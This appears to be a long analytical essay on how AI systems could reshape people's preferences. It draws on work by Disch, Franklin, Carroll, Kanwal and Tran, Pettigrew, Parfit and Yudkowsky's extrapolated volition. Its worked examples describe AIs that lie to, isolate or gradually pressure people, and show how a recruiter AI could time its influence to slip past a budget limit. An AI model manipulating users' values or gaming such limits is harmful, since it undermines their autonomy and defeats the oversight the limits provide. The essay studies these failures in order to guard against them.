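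In *Democratic Representation and the Constituency Paradox* (2012), the political theorist Lisa Disch argues that representing people helps to create the interests that officials claim merely to stand for. Many scholars judge representation by how well politicians respond to interests that voters already have, a standard that *Constituency Deliberation* (2015) calls the "bedrock norm". But studies of public opinion suggest that these interests emerge after voters have engaged with their representatives. If so, a close match between what voters want and what a politician does is weak evidence of good representation, because an effective propagandist who responds to wants created by propaganda would produce the same match as a faithful servant.

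Disch (2011) faults the expectation that politicians follow voters' preferences. Researchers who hold it may conclude that voters aren't competent when they find that those preferences depend on context. She sees mobilising people as part of a representative's work, and proposes "reflexivity" as the measure of whether that work is legitimate. Reflexivity is roughly how well the political system as a whole lets people question and contest what others claim on their behalf. In Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she describes a tension between wanting control over representatives and wanting creativity from them. Creative representatives "will bring things out of us" that people may not have imagined, which is similar to what students want from a good teacher.

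If representation created all of people's preferences, there would be no independent standard for judging whether a campaign was good or bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Thomas Fossen takes a middle position, that the people represented can exist before representation and still be partly its product. Disch's test also relies on rivals, such as opposition parties, journalists and campaigners, who can object to how a politician describes voters' interests and be heard by voters. An AI much more powerful than its critics might face no effective opposition, so the test would need institutions that don't yet exist.

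### Preferences about how preferences change

Someone can be happy with a preference and still object to how they got it. A man who has always wanted to enjoy exercise might be pleased to find that he now does, and then angry to learn that his fitness app has been hypnotising him.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, would call his wish to enjoy exercise a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. His objection to hypnosis is a preference-change preference, which concerns how preferences form. The paper uses such preferences to separate permissible changes, such as learning and deliberate work on one's own character, from impermissible ones, such as manipulation and induced addiction. Its reason, which comes from the philosopher Ben Colburn, is that a process people are unaware of interferes with their autonomy,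 because they can't correctly understand why they have the preferences it gave them.

Franklin and colleagues also collect more specific tests. A draft of the EU's AI Act prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distort people's behaviour in a harmful way. Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Thaler objects to "sludge", which includes needless obstacles that serve a company at its customers' expense.

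These tests work best for influences that resemble persuasion. But the same paper points out that people also tend to prefer activities they find easy. If an AI writes all of someone's letters for ten years, that person may lose the skill and come to dislike writing. The AI hasn't lied or hidden anything, and the user may have had good reasons for using it each time. Whether the change is permissible seems to depend on whether the user minds losing an interest in this way, and many people have never considered the question.

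### Informed people who change their minds

An AI may not know which preferences to serve even when nobody has hidden anything. Suppose Alice knows a great deal about nutrition and wants to live as long as possible. Two years later, after nursing a dying friend, she knows just as much but cares more about enjoying the time she has. The AI can't choose between these two preferences by asking which is better informed.

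Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that it is unclear what alignment with a person means once that person's preferences change. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, so preferences aren't basic enough to be the target. They argue that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. For an AI that helps with many parts of someone's life, the standard they propose is the ideal of a good assistant.

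A good human assistant would probably remember Alice's first request, ask what had changed, and then help her live as she now wanted. An assistant that had spent the two years steering her towards the second view would fall short of this ideal, even if it was just as helpful afterwards. However, people's expectations of assistants come from human ones, who have limited influence over their employers and don't talk to a whole country every day, so the role gives little guidance about how much influence is too much.

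### Five conditions on the path that values take

An AI could avoid the question by choosing only policies that are at least as good as inaction by every set of values a person might come to hold. Carroll and colleagues proposed this as a cautious criterion. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always meets the criterion and would probably often be the recommendation. They look for limits that still allow an AI to change people.

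Their model treats a person's values as part of the state of the world, which interaction alters along with everything else. At each step, the person's next values and beliefs depend on their present ones, on the circumstances, on what the AI does, and on how it frames options and asks questions. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but it may use only policies that meet five conditions:

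- Inner coherence limits the conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, added up over time. For example, someone may work longer hours to support their family and end up neglecting the family.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, looking back with the values they hold at the end, would have preferred some readily available alternative.
- Bounded influence limits how far the AI moves the person's values from where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
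- Epistemic integrity requires that the expected error in any factual belief that shapes the person's preferences doesn't grow from one step to the next. It doesn't apply to moral disagreements.
- Empowerment under uncertainty asks the AI to preserve the person's ability to shape their own future, especially when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran describe this condition only in words and give formulas for the other four.

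To define bounded influence, let w̄_t(a) be the person's average values at time t under policy a. The average covers the different ways events might turn out. If a₀ is the baseline policy, the AI's influence at time t is the distance

Δ_t = d(w̄_t(a), w̄_t(a₀))

and the policy must satisfy two limits:

Σ_t Δ_t ≤ B, and Δ_t ≤ δ for every t

B limits total influence, and δ sets a limit at each step. The choice of d depends on how the designers represent values. If they use a list of numbers, d could be ordinary geometric distance.

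The baseline may be minimal intervention. For an AI that teaches, it might instead be what a human tutor would have done. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, since protecting their agency may then require intervention. They leave the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits open, and don't regard their five conditions as the only correct ones.

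### A tutor and a recruiter

Suppose Maya is a student who cares mostly about her career. She gives living and working in a commune a weight of 2 out of 10, and without any AI it would stay there. Either of two AIs could raise it to 8 within a year.

The tutor gives Maya history and philosophy to read, presents the case for and against communal life, and introduces her to people who joined a commune and people who left one. The weight rises by half a point a month. The recruiter, which works for the commune, discovers that she is lonely. It tells her falsely that hardly anyone leaves, and keeps her away from friends who might object. The weight jumps to 8 in the first month and stays there. By the end of the year her values are the same either way, and she would keep them even after learning how she acquired them.

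| Standard | Tutor | Recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of Maya's values at the start, or no-AI counterfactual | Bad for her career, though her early values may have welcomed learning | Bad for her career, and worse if she already objected to lies |
| Self-endorsing policy | May fail, because the recruiter gets her to the commune sooner | May pass for the same reason |
| Preferences about preference change (Franklin and colleagues) | Passes if she accepts learning as a way to change | Fails, because it avoids her reflective judgement |
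| Standards for the AI's role (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | Passes as a good tutor | Fails as an adviser she should be able to trust |
| Five conditions (Kanwal and Tran) | Passes if the limits on conflict and influence are loose enough | Fails epistemic integrity |

How Maya came to her new values can matter even if the tutor and the recruiter would have led her to the same ones. One reason is that Maya herself may care. Another is that the tutor's method responds to the facts. If life in the commune had been miserable, the people who left would have told her so, and she might have kept to her career. The recruiter's method would have worked equally well for a miserable commune or a pyramid scheme. How her values changed is therefore evidence about whether they are good for her.

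The recruiter fails Kanwal and Tran's conditions because it lies, but their other conditions separate the two AIs less well. The tutor may leave Maya torn between her career and her new ideals for months, which counts against it under the inner coherence condition. The recruiter's sudden conversion may cause much less conflict.

The limits on influence also give mixed results. The tutor's distance from the baseline rises steadily from 0.5 after the first month to 6 after the twelfth, for a total of 39. The recruiter's is 6 in every month, for a total of 72. A budget of B = 50 would allow the tutor and stop the recruiter, but δ can't separate them because both reach a distance of 6. Kanwal and Tran present δ as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline at any one time. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each month's distance with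 the previous month's. The largest monthly change would then be 0.5 for the tutor and 6 for the recruiter.

A recruiter could also get around the budget by waiting eleven months and moving Maya to 8 in the twelfth, which would bring its total to only 6. If the baseline includes a human tutor who would have changed her at the same pace as the AI tutor, the AI tutor's total falls to 0 and the original recruiter's to 33, so both are within the budget. The formula compares averages, so it would register no influence from an AI that tossed a coin to decide whether to push someone's values up or down by the same amount. Unriggable learning has the same weakness.

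The amount of influence therefore seems a poor guide to whether it is legitimate. Capping the amount may still be a useful safeguard when nobody can inspect an AI's methods, because it limits how much damage a bad method can do. But whether the influence on Maya is legitimate depends mainly on the method. If the recruiter stopped lying but called her whenever she was loneliest, it might satisfy epistemic integrity and still manipulate her.

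### Standards that the AI can shape

Maya's objection to manipulation is one of her values, and an AI could change it. A recruiter might first persuade her that strong-minded people don't mind pressure, then pressure her with her approval. The same thing could happen slowly to a whole society. People who grow up with AI companions might see ordinary help where their grandparents would have seen manipulation. The AI would then be shaping the standards for judging how values change, as well as the values themselves.

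Designers could respond by fixing the standards as people's views about acceptable influence on a given date. The AI could not change those standards through later persuasion. Fixing only these views would also restrict people less than fixing all their values. The ancient Greeks, for example, could have fixed rules of honest argument for their machine and left open whether to seek glorious deaths in battle.

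But views about acceptable influence can be as mistaken as any others. In 1960 many American doctors thought it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and an AI fixed to their standards would still be hiding diagnoses today. Novikov (2022) warns in *Humanity as an entity* that an AI that can't change its rule for extrapolating values is stuck forever with people's first guess. Fixed standards would also favour some ways of life. A rule that values should change only through calm reflection suits philosophers better than people who feel closest to their real values in prayer, love or grief. Franklin and colleagues observe that even the usual conditions for idealising preferences, such as full information and no pressure, reflect meta-preferences that some people may not share.

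The alternative is to let people revise the standards according to their own values. Novikov proposes that an AI deciding how to extrapolate people's values should also consult their values about how to do it. Suppose a group alters its members' minds to make them care intensely about one issue, hoping to influence the AI. A simple rule that adds up current values would reward the group. A recursive rule would take into account that people don't want the AI to respond to such tampering, and would count only changes that people consider genuine.

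Novikov accepts that the recursion would never produce an answer without a starting rule. Designers therefore still have to choose one, as they do with Yudkowsky's temporary first procedure. A commenter questioned whether a model of human values would be better at judging itself than at judging other things. If an AI has misunderstood what people want, it may also have misunderstood how they would want it to correct the mistake.

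Small revisions can also add up to a large change. Suppose each set of standards permits a successor that allows up to 10% more pressure on people than it does. After twenty such revisions, the standards could allow about 6.7 times as much pressure as the first set (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7), although every revision followed the rules in force at the time. People might have learned that their early fears were exaggerated, or the AI might have worn them down. The result would meet the latest standards in either case, so meeting them can't show which happened. Designers could prevent this drift by giving the original standards a permanent veto, but that would also let the doctors of 1960 stop an AI from telling patients the truth.

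## Whether a fixed reference point stops an AI from changing people

An AI that serves people's values as they stood on a given date gains nothing by trying to change that standard. It may still gain by changing people's current values, because those values affect how people live, and the fixed standard can rank some ways of living above others. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her assistant, studied when this happens.

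### A model in which the reward function changes

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step the AI observes the state of the world and acts, the world moves to a new state, and a single reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function change as well. Their model has five parts:

- the possible states of the world outside the person;
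- the person's possible cognitive states, written θ, which cover whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
- the actions open to the AI;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action;
- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state, which gives the score that the person in that state would assign to any step.

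The model includes only "reachable" cognitive states, meaning those that some policy could bring about. It also assumes that the AI knows all five parts. No real system does, but the assumption shows which difficulties would remain even with perfect knowledge of people's changing values.

A person in one cognitive state can score steps that they take in another. Each policy a therefore has a separate expected total for every θ:

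U_θ(a) = E[R_θ(step 1) + … + R_θ(step H)]

H is the horizon, the number of steps the AI plans for. The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories is normatively ambiguous because no policy gives the highest U_θ for every reachable θ. The scores for each step are:

| Who judges the step | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his natural values | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

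Showing the content makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural values.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, a₀, in which the AI does nothing. The AI influences a person if its policy changes the probabilities of how the person's cognitive state develops, compared with a₀. The AI has an influence incentive if every policy that is best by its objective influences the person. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only influence the AI could use to raise its reward.

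### How far ahead the AI plans

Suppose the AI scores each step by the values Bob holds when the step begins. Bob starts with his natural values, so showing him the content scores −100 the first time. That converts him, so each later showing scores 100. Over H steps, always showing the content scores 100(H − 2) in total, while never showing it scores 10H. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. With three they are 100 and 30, so it converts him.

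If Bob hates the idea this much, his natural values should arguably give conversion a lower score when the plan is longer. But the converted Bob could then raise the score he gives it, and the two could keep adjusting their scores in response to each other forever. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

Scoring each moment by the values the person holds at that moment can favor influence even when both the original and the changed values rank it lower. In another of their examples, a person's original values give 5 points to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the changed values give 25 and 20. Both sets of values rank being left alone higher by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving the person alone scores 15. Influencing them twice and then stopping scores 45: 0 under the original values, then 20 and 25 under the changed ones. The AI influences the person because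 the changed values give both options higher scores.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two reward functions, no chance events and an irreversible change of values. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, there is an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. This is because the reward lost in bringing about the change is fixed, while the gain from it grows with every further step.

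Planning less far ahead prevents an AI from influencing people in ways that take many steps or are rewarded slowly, but it can also make the AI overlook later harm. For example, a clickbait headline gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later. An AI that plans one step ahead chooses the clickbait, while one that plans further may avoid it.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A video service might choose one video at a time, picking the one with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session. If the developers keep retraining the predictor on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, the service ends up with the same policy as an AI that plans the entire session.

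### Fixed values and changed people

The obvious fix is to score every step by the person's initial values, which is a snapshot without idealisation. This protects Bob if he starts with his natural values, but it fails for Derek, in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet he will dislike it, and each further step will score −10 by his new values. By his initial values, however, the best policy is to turn him into a poet and keep encouraging him. After 100 steps he has lost 1,000 points by his new values, but this loss doesn't count under his initial values, so the best policy would be the same even if he lost 1,000 points per step.

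In Derek's case, the change of values is a side effect of the life he wanted. An AI can also change someone's values as a means of satisfying the original ones. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original values, the score for his intake rises from −1 to 0. By his new values, the same intake scores −5, because he is now anxious and still missing his target. More generally, because people act on their values, a fixed standard that depends on what people do can give an AI a reason to change their values.

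A fixed standard can also give an AI a reason to stop people from changing. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps a person in a cooking game. At first the person enjoys only delivering finished plates, but they grow to like whatever they do. Delivering one onion would move their preference halfway towards onions. They would then work in a different part of the kitchen and deliver fewer plates, which is a worse outcome when judged by their initial values. The robot therefore has a reason to block them from picking up the onion, even when delivering it would help them win.

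A fixed reference point can cause lock-in, the preservation of one set of values against changes people would otherwise have made. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his values, the best policy by those values is to keep him that way. If he recovers by chance, the AI converts him again, even though the recovered Bob would score that conversion at −100. Periodically updating the AI's record of his values might not help either, because the converted Bob would ask to stay a conspiracy theorist.

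### Eight ways to choose whose values count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be very useful.

| Objective | Whose values judge | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards changing people into those who give higher scores |
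| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections; converts Bob even with a one-step plan |
| Initial reward | Those the person holds at the start | Later changes can't affect the standard | Lock-in; makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would hold at each step had the AI done nothing | Leaves room for growth without the AI | Can't use improvements the AI might help with; still fails Derek |
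| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step, with the AI limited to policies that leave the development of values as it would be under inaction | Rules out influence altogether | Also rules out good influence, and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those the person holds now, one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Chooses clickbait; makes the AI less capable |
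| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designers choose | If one set is correct, the AI should use it | Someone must choose it, and it can favour moving people away from it |
| Pareto-unambiguous desirability | All reachable sets of values | No possible self does worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward has an especially odd result for Derek. The AI pushes him to live as a poet until the last step, then stops so that his ambition returns and he approves of years he hated at the time.

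Some of these objectives resemble current practice. A recommender system that learns from clicks roughly maximises real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after it has had its effect on them. (If each answer counts as a single step, the same training resembles myopic reward.)

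The natural shifts objective corresponds to a no-AI counterfactual without idealisation. It doesn't help Derek, because without the AI he would keep his ambition and still rank the poet's life highly.

Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward. They do not object to such a reward if the chosen values lead to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone could identify those values in a complex setting. Even the right values could favour moving people away from those values, as Derek's ambition did. An AI might serve an idealised humanity by making actual people less like it.

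Another of their cases has exactly the same scores as Bob's. Diana is tired and on the sofa with her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she doesn't want nudges. When energised, she wants them even for times when she is tired. Many people would protect Bob's original values but follow the energised Diana's preference. If an AI might face either case and the two look the same in its model, no general formula can give both answers.

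### Requiring every possible self to agree

The last objective in the table, the cautious criterion that Kanwal and Tran criticised, tries to avoid this choice. A policy a is unambiguously desirable if

U_θ(a) ≥ U_θ(a₀) for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which no other passing policy does better by some values and at least as well by all the others. It can do this without comparing one self's scores with another's.

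The test works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor and both future Taylors agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But Bob's natural self vetoes any conspiracy content, because by his values inaction scores 30 over three steps, while showing the content once scores −100 + 10 + 10 = −80. The numbers are the same for Diana, so her tired self vetoes every nudge to exercise. Vetoes increase with the range of people someone could become, and an AI that can change people greatly makes that range very large.

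A unanimity rule can also permit influence that looks doubtful. Every possible Charlie prefers drinking two units of water to one, so the rule permits frightening him into drinking two. The anxiety doesn't count against this policy because it lowers each anxious Charlie's scores for both policies equally.

A simpler version of the test involves only two selves. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers a government that nudges a contentedly childless person to adopt. The new parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes Thaler and Sunstein's test, which relies on people's own judgement afterwards, although it worked by giving the person a new goal. Pettigrew's other example is Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is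 no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love that particular child and be glad she went ahead, but that seems a bad reason not to wait.

Asking people both before and after would block these two nudges. Carroll and colleagues credit Pettigrew with this stronger test and describe their own as a generalisation of it. But Pettigrew argues that the stronger test fails too, and looks for a replacement that weights a person's different selves.

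### How far this counts against extrapolated volition

Derek's example depends partly on a limit of the model. Its reward functions score the AI's actions and the outside world, but can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another. Derek's initial reward function therefore can't directly penalize his becoming someone who hates his life. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that letting people evaluate such changes would better capture their autonomy.

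Extrapolated volition doesn't have to share this limit. The idealised values E(w₀) can score a complete future, including how people in it feel about their lives. Carroll and colleagues' mathematics allows for this, since they prove that any objective that scores complete histories, including changes in values, is equivalent to an ordinary decision problem with one fixed reward function, provided the AI keeps track of the history. Their examples therefore show that keeping a standard constant isn't enough to protect people, but a constant standard with the right content still could.

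Suppose the idealised Derek gives 6 points to each year he lives as a poet, and subtracts k points for each point of misery he will suffer. A year in which he suffers 10 points of misery is then worth

6 − 10k

If k is 0.8, the year is worth −2 and the AI leaves him alone. If k is 0.3, it is worth 3 and the AI pushes him into poetry. For the AI to leave him alone, he must care about his later self enough that k is above 0.6. Vividly imagining the life might raise k. But Derek's ambition was to be a poet even without happiness, and some people would stand by such an ambition after full reflection. Anyone who still thinks the AI should spare him must hold that his later self has a claim that his earlier self can't give away. That is an objection to the authority of the earlier values, and idealising those values further doesn't answer it.

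As a side effect, even a high k gives the AI a reason to alter Derek's tastes. If the AI changed him so that he enjoyed being a poet, each year would be worth the full 6 points, compared with 0 for inaction and −2 for the miserable poet when k is 0.8. Derek might be delighted to enjoy writing, but if the AI achieves this with a drug or by years of flattery, it has treated him much as Alice's assistant treated her. The reply about later misery works only if the idealised values also include a concern for how people come to be content.

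The AI would have to estimate k as well. If the true figure is 0.8 and the AI's estimate is 0.5, it values the miserable year at +1 and chooses the wrong policy. Carroll and colleagues see two ways to find a person's "true reward function", if one exists. Researchers could model every bias in the person's answers, or put the person in ideal conditions and ask. They think the first is impossible in general and that the ideal conditions can't be achieved.

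CEV also protects people by acting only where their wishes converge. Humanity probably has no common view on whether Derek should write poetry, so the AI would leave his career alone. This protection helps less when people agree on a goal. If nearly everyone on reflection wants an end to war, an AI could pursue it by strengthening treaties or by making people care less about their countries. Agreement on peace doesn't settle whether the second method is acceptable.

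### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers disagree about whether people have any reason to serve values they no longer hold. Parfit notes that some desires apply only if they last, as when someone wants to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still want to then. Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines working for fifty years to save Venice and paying into a preservation fund, then losing interest because of a new passion. If a desire's weight depends on how long it was held but not on when, it could be irrational for Parfit to stop paying, even without ever wanting Venice saved again. Parfit expects this conclusion to embarrass anyone who thinks we should weigh our desires without regard to when we have them. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, attributes to Parfit the thesis that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about, and doubts the case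 for it.

An AI that serves a snapshot of people's values can end up serving everyone's past desires after they no longer have them. Idealisation will drop desires that people wanted fulfilled only if they still had them, but not desires without that condition.

Future values raise the opposite problem. Parfit borrows Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. The young man could treat both sets of values as mere preferences and keep a respectable career open. But Parfit argues that he can't rationally give his future values equal weight if he thinks they are worthless. When a reason rests on an ideal, a person has to give priority to the ideals they now accept.

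But in twenty years the older man can use the same argument against the younger one. Carroll and colleagues link Parfit's view to the initial reward objective, possibly with an AI that replans as time passes. Replanning each day would stop the payments to Venice, but the AI's standard each day would then reflect any influence it had on the man's values the day before.

Pettigrew doesn't give priority to the values a person holds at any one time. *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes how Pettigrew, while deciding whether to adopt a child, came to think of a person as a collective whose members have different values. A University of Bristol summary compares combining those values to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. Pettigrew takes the person's overall utility to be a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, and most of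 the work is in setting the weights.

If Bob's natural values get weight q and his converted values get 1 − q, showing him the content is worth 100 − 200q per step and doing nothing is worth 110q − 100. Doing nothing is therefore better when q is above about 0.65. Diana's case has the same threshold, so an AI that should protect Bob but nudge Diana needs different weights for the two, and the scores don't determine those weights.

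The threshold also depends on measuring Bob's scores before and after his conversion on a common scale. If the converted Bob's scores were twice as large, the threshold would rise to about 0.78. The economist John Harsanyi faced the same problem in *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953). According to Carroll and colleagues, he based welfare on what people say they prefer, and had to assume that their judgements before and after a change of taste are comparable. Carroll and colleagues raise two further difficulties for Pettigrew's weights. Bob's natural scores may already reflect how much he cares about a future as a happy conspiracy theorist, so it is unclear what the weights should add. And if people set new weights at every decision, their plans may be inconsistent with one another.

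### Adding beliefs to the model

Kanwal and Tran, who extend Carroll and colleagues' work, track beliefs separately from preferences, so their conditions can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob increases the error in his beliefs, which the epistemic integrity condition forbids. A nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana, so it can be allowed if the other limits are loose enough.

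In Carroll and colleagues' terms, the well-being that Kanwal and Tran's AI tries to improve is still a privileged reward, with limits on how the AI may pursue it. For Derek, the most important limit is reflective endorsement. If he became an unhappy poet, then at the end of the period he would much prefer a life he could easily have had, so the AI may not push him into poetry. But as Kanwal and Tran accept, this result depends on when the period ends. Derek might be miserable after one year as a poet and proud of his work after twenty, so a designer who picks the end date also picks which of his judgments can rule out the push.

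## Whether the circle returns inside the idealised reflection

A snapshot fixes w₀, the values the idealisation starts from, so that the AI can't change them. But E stands for a long process of learning and reflection, and parts of it can depend on its own result. People have to become wiser by some standard, and they may not have a good one until they are wiser. If they learn everything the AI knows, they may also learn how it will respond to their conclusions, and change the conclusions for that reason.

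### Wiser by whose standard

A reader asked Yudkowsky whether the best goal might be the vision of a few rare people, which everyone else would share once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn what "wise enough" means only by looking at people's own judgement of wisdom. This could be circular, because the judgement that matters is supposed to be that of their wiser selves.

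He illustrated the problem with a nonsense word. Nobody can ask what they would mean by "flongy" if they were flongier, because the question has no content until the word has a meaning. The circular rule accepts a definition of wisdom, W, if a person would choose W after becoming wiser according to W. Far too many definitions pass this test. If wisdom means obeying a guru, a more obedient person will say that wisdom means obeying the guru. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the same weakness in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), where he observes that someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips could sincerely call the brainwashing "seeing the light".

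Yudkowsky's solution is to begin with improvements that don't mention wisdom:

- W₁ is the definition a person would choose if they knew more and thought faster.
- W₂ is the definition they would choose once they were wiser according to W₁.
- W₃ is the definition they would choose once they were wiser according to W₂, and so on.

Each definition now depends only on earlier ones. The process reaches a steady state if some round returns the definition it started with.

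The first step works because people can test knowledge and skill without agreeing on what wisdom is. *Position* points out that the phrase "if we knew more, thought faster" presupposes accuracy and competence, which anyone can check against the outside world today. The later steps can't be checked this way. The paper calls CEV "volitional all the way down", since what makes an answer correct is still what people would want.

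The order of questions matters within a round too. Yudkowsky would have the AI ask whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition before working out what that volition is. Fred's hatred of Steve then drops out before it can influence anything else. Carlsmith asks why the wish to be rid of a desire should override the desire, since both are just desires. In Yudkowsky's procedure, the wish prevails because the AI considers it first. In a different order, Fred's hatred could influence whether it is included.

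The rule doesn't guarantee that the definitions settle. They would if each round shrank the differences between them by a fixed factor, but nobody has shown that ideas of wisdom converge this way. Suppose a woman thinks, once she knows more, that wise people defer to tradition. Her more deferential self studies the tradition and finds that its greatest teachers told their pupils to think for themselves. The self who thinks for herself then notices how often clever individuals have gone wrong, and concludes that wise people defer to tradition. The odd-numbered definitions (W₁, W₃, W₅) favour tradition and the even-numbered ones (W₂, W₄, W₆) favour independence, so her answer depends on whether the AI stops after an odd or an even number of rounds.

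The definitions can also stop changing too soon. A man who thinks that wisdom means ignoring critics of his faith will ignore them more thoroughly as he becomes wiser by that standard, so his definition never changes. Giving him the facts before the first round might prevent this, but he wouldn't have chosen to hear them. Carlsmith asks whether an idealisation procedure should force all the facts on someone like him. If it does, the designers have put their respect for truth ahead of his idea of how to reflect.

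Yudkowsky would let the AI use the extrapolation before it is finished. He wants the AI to keep track of "distance", roughly how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves will put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down.

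This is prudent, but someone has to decide how much distance is too much. Carlsmith compares this to a game of naming the largest number. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years would settle what that person values, a hundred copies thinking for a billion years could surely check their conclusions.

### A verdict that defeats itself

Arbital describes CEV in terms of what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. That knowledge may include what the AI is about to do. If the AI does whatever the idealised people decide, they can infer its action from their own verdict, and knowing the action may change the verdict.

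Suppose a town's footbridge has collapsed, and the AI will rebuild it if and only if the idealised townspeople want it to. If they know that it will, they would rather do the work themselves, because a shared project would bring the neighbours together. If they know that it won't, they also know that nobody else will get round to it, so they want the AI to step in. Let y be 1 if their verdict favours rebuilding and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be 1 if the AI rebuilds and 0 if it doesn't. The AI's obedience means that r = y. The townspeople's reaction means that y = 1 − r. Together these give

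y = 1 − y

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies this.

In the banana example, the person's wants changed after the AI acted. Here the bridge is still down and no living person has changed, so the contradiction comes entirely from what the idealised people know about the AI.

People of the opposite temperament come to accept whatever they know is coming. For them y = r, so both verdicts are consistent, and their values don't determine the verdict.

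The contradiction disappears if the idealised people score complete histories instead of reacting to a predicted act. Each history includes what the AI does and everything that follows. The scores here are made up.

| Complete history | Score | Can the AI bring it about by rebuilding or doing nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| The townspeople rebuild the bridge | 9 | No, because nobody gets round to it |
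| The AI rebuilds the bridge | 6 | Yes, by rebuilding |
| The bridge stays down | 2 | Yes, by doing nothing |

The AI rebuilds, because 6 is more than 2. The townspeople may still wish they had done it themselves, but the 9 in the table already reflects that wish. Their earlier reaction went wrong because they compared the AI's rebuilding with a history that wasn't going to happen. The table also suggests that the AI might do better by organising a work party.

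In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano compares using idealised judgement to evaluate possible worlds with using it to evaluate actions. He sees advantages in judging actions, because possible worlds are vast and people might have to become very different to evaluate them, while actions are "close to home". Judging actions can also avoid the contradiction, as long as people score each possible action assuming the AI takes it, and aren't told which one it will take.

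So the idealised people can be told what would follow from each action, but not which action the AI will choose. Many other facts could reveal that choice. An AI that predicts well may know how many people will cross the river next year, or what the local newspaper will print in June, and either fact could reveal whether the bridge gets rebuilt. "Everything the AI knew" therefore has to leave out any fact that reveals the AI's choice. People can be given such facts only in conditional form, for example that 400 people a day would cross if the AI rebuilt the bridge. This may be enough, since Christiano argues that the reflection only has to be as wise as the AI. If the AI can't foresee that people would like an action's benefits, those benefits don't affect its choice.

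It is harder to keep people from knowing their own verdict, because whoever fills in the table can read off what the AI will do. The procedure therefore has to accept the completed scores and refuse any revision prompted by the result. But people sometimes learn what they want from their reaction to a decision, and this rule would exclude what they learn. For example, someone who tosses a coin to choose between two jobs and is disappointed by the result may realise they wanted the other one.

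### Influence without contact

Under Christiano's 2012 definition, the AI tries to raise a number that hypothetical people return after a long deliberation, and it cannot causally influence them. One reader still worried that the AI could use what the reader called acausal control to get them to return a goal that is easy to satisfy.

Two calculators in different cities give the same answer to the same sum, although no signal passes between them. Similarly, if the hypothetical people simulate the AI, its decision-making happens both in the real machine and in their simulation. When the AI decides how to behave, it therefore also determines what they find in the simulation.

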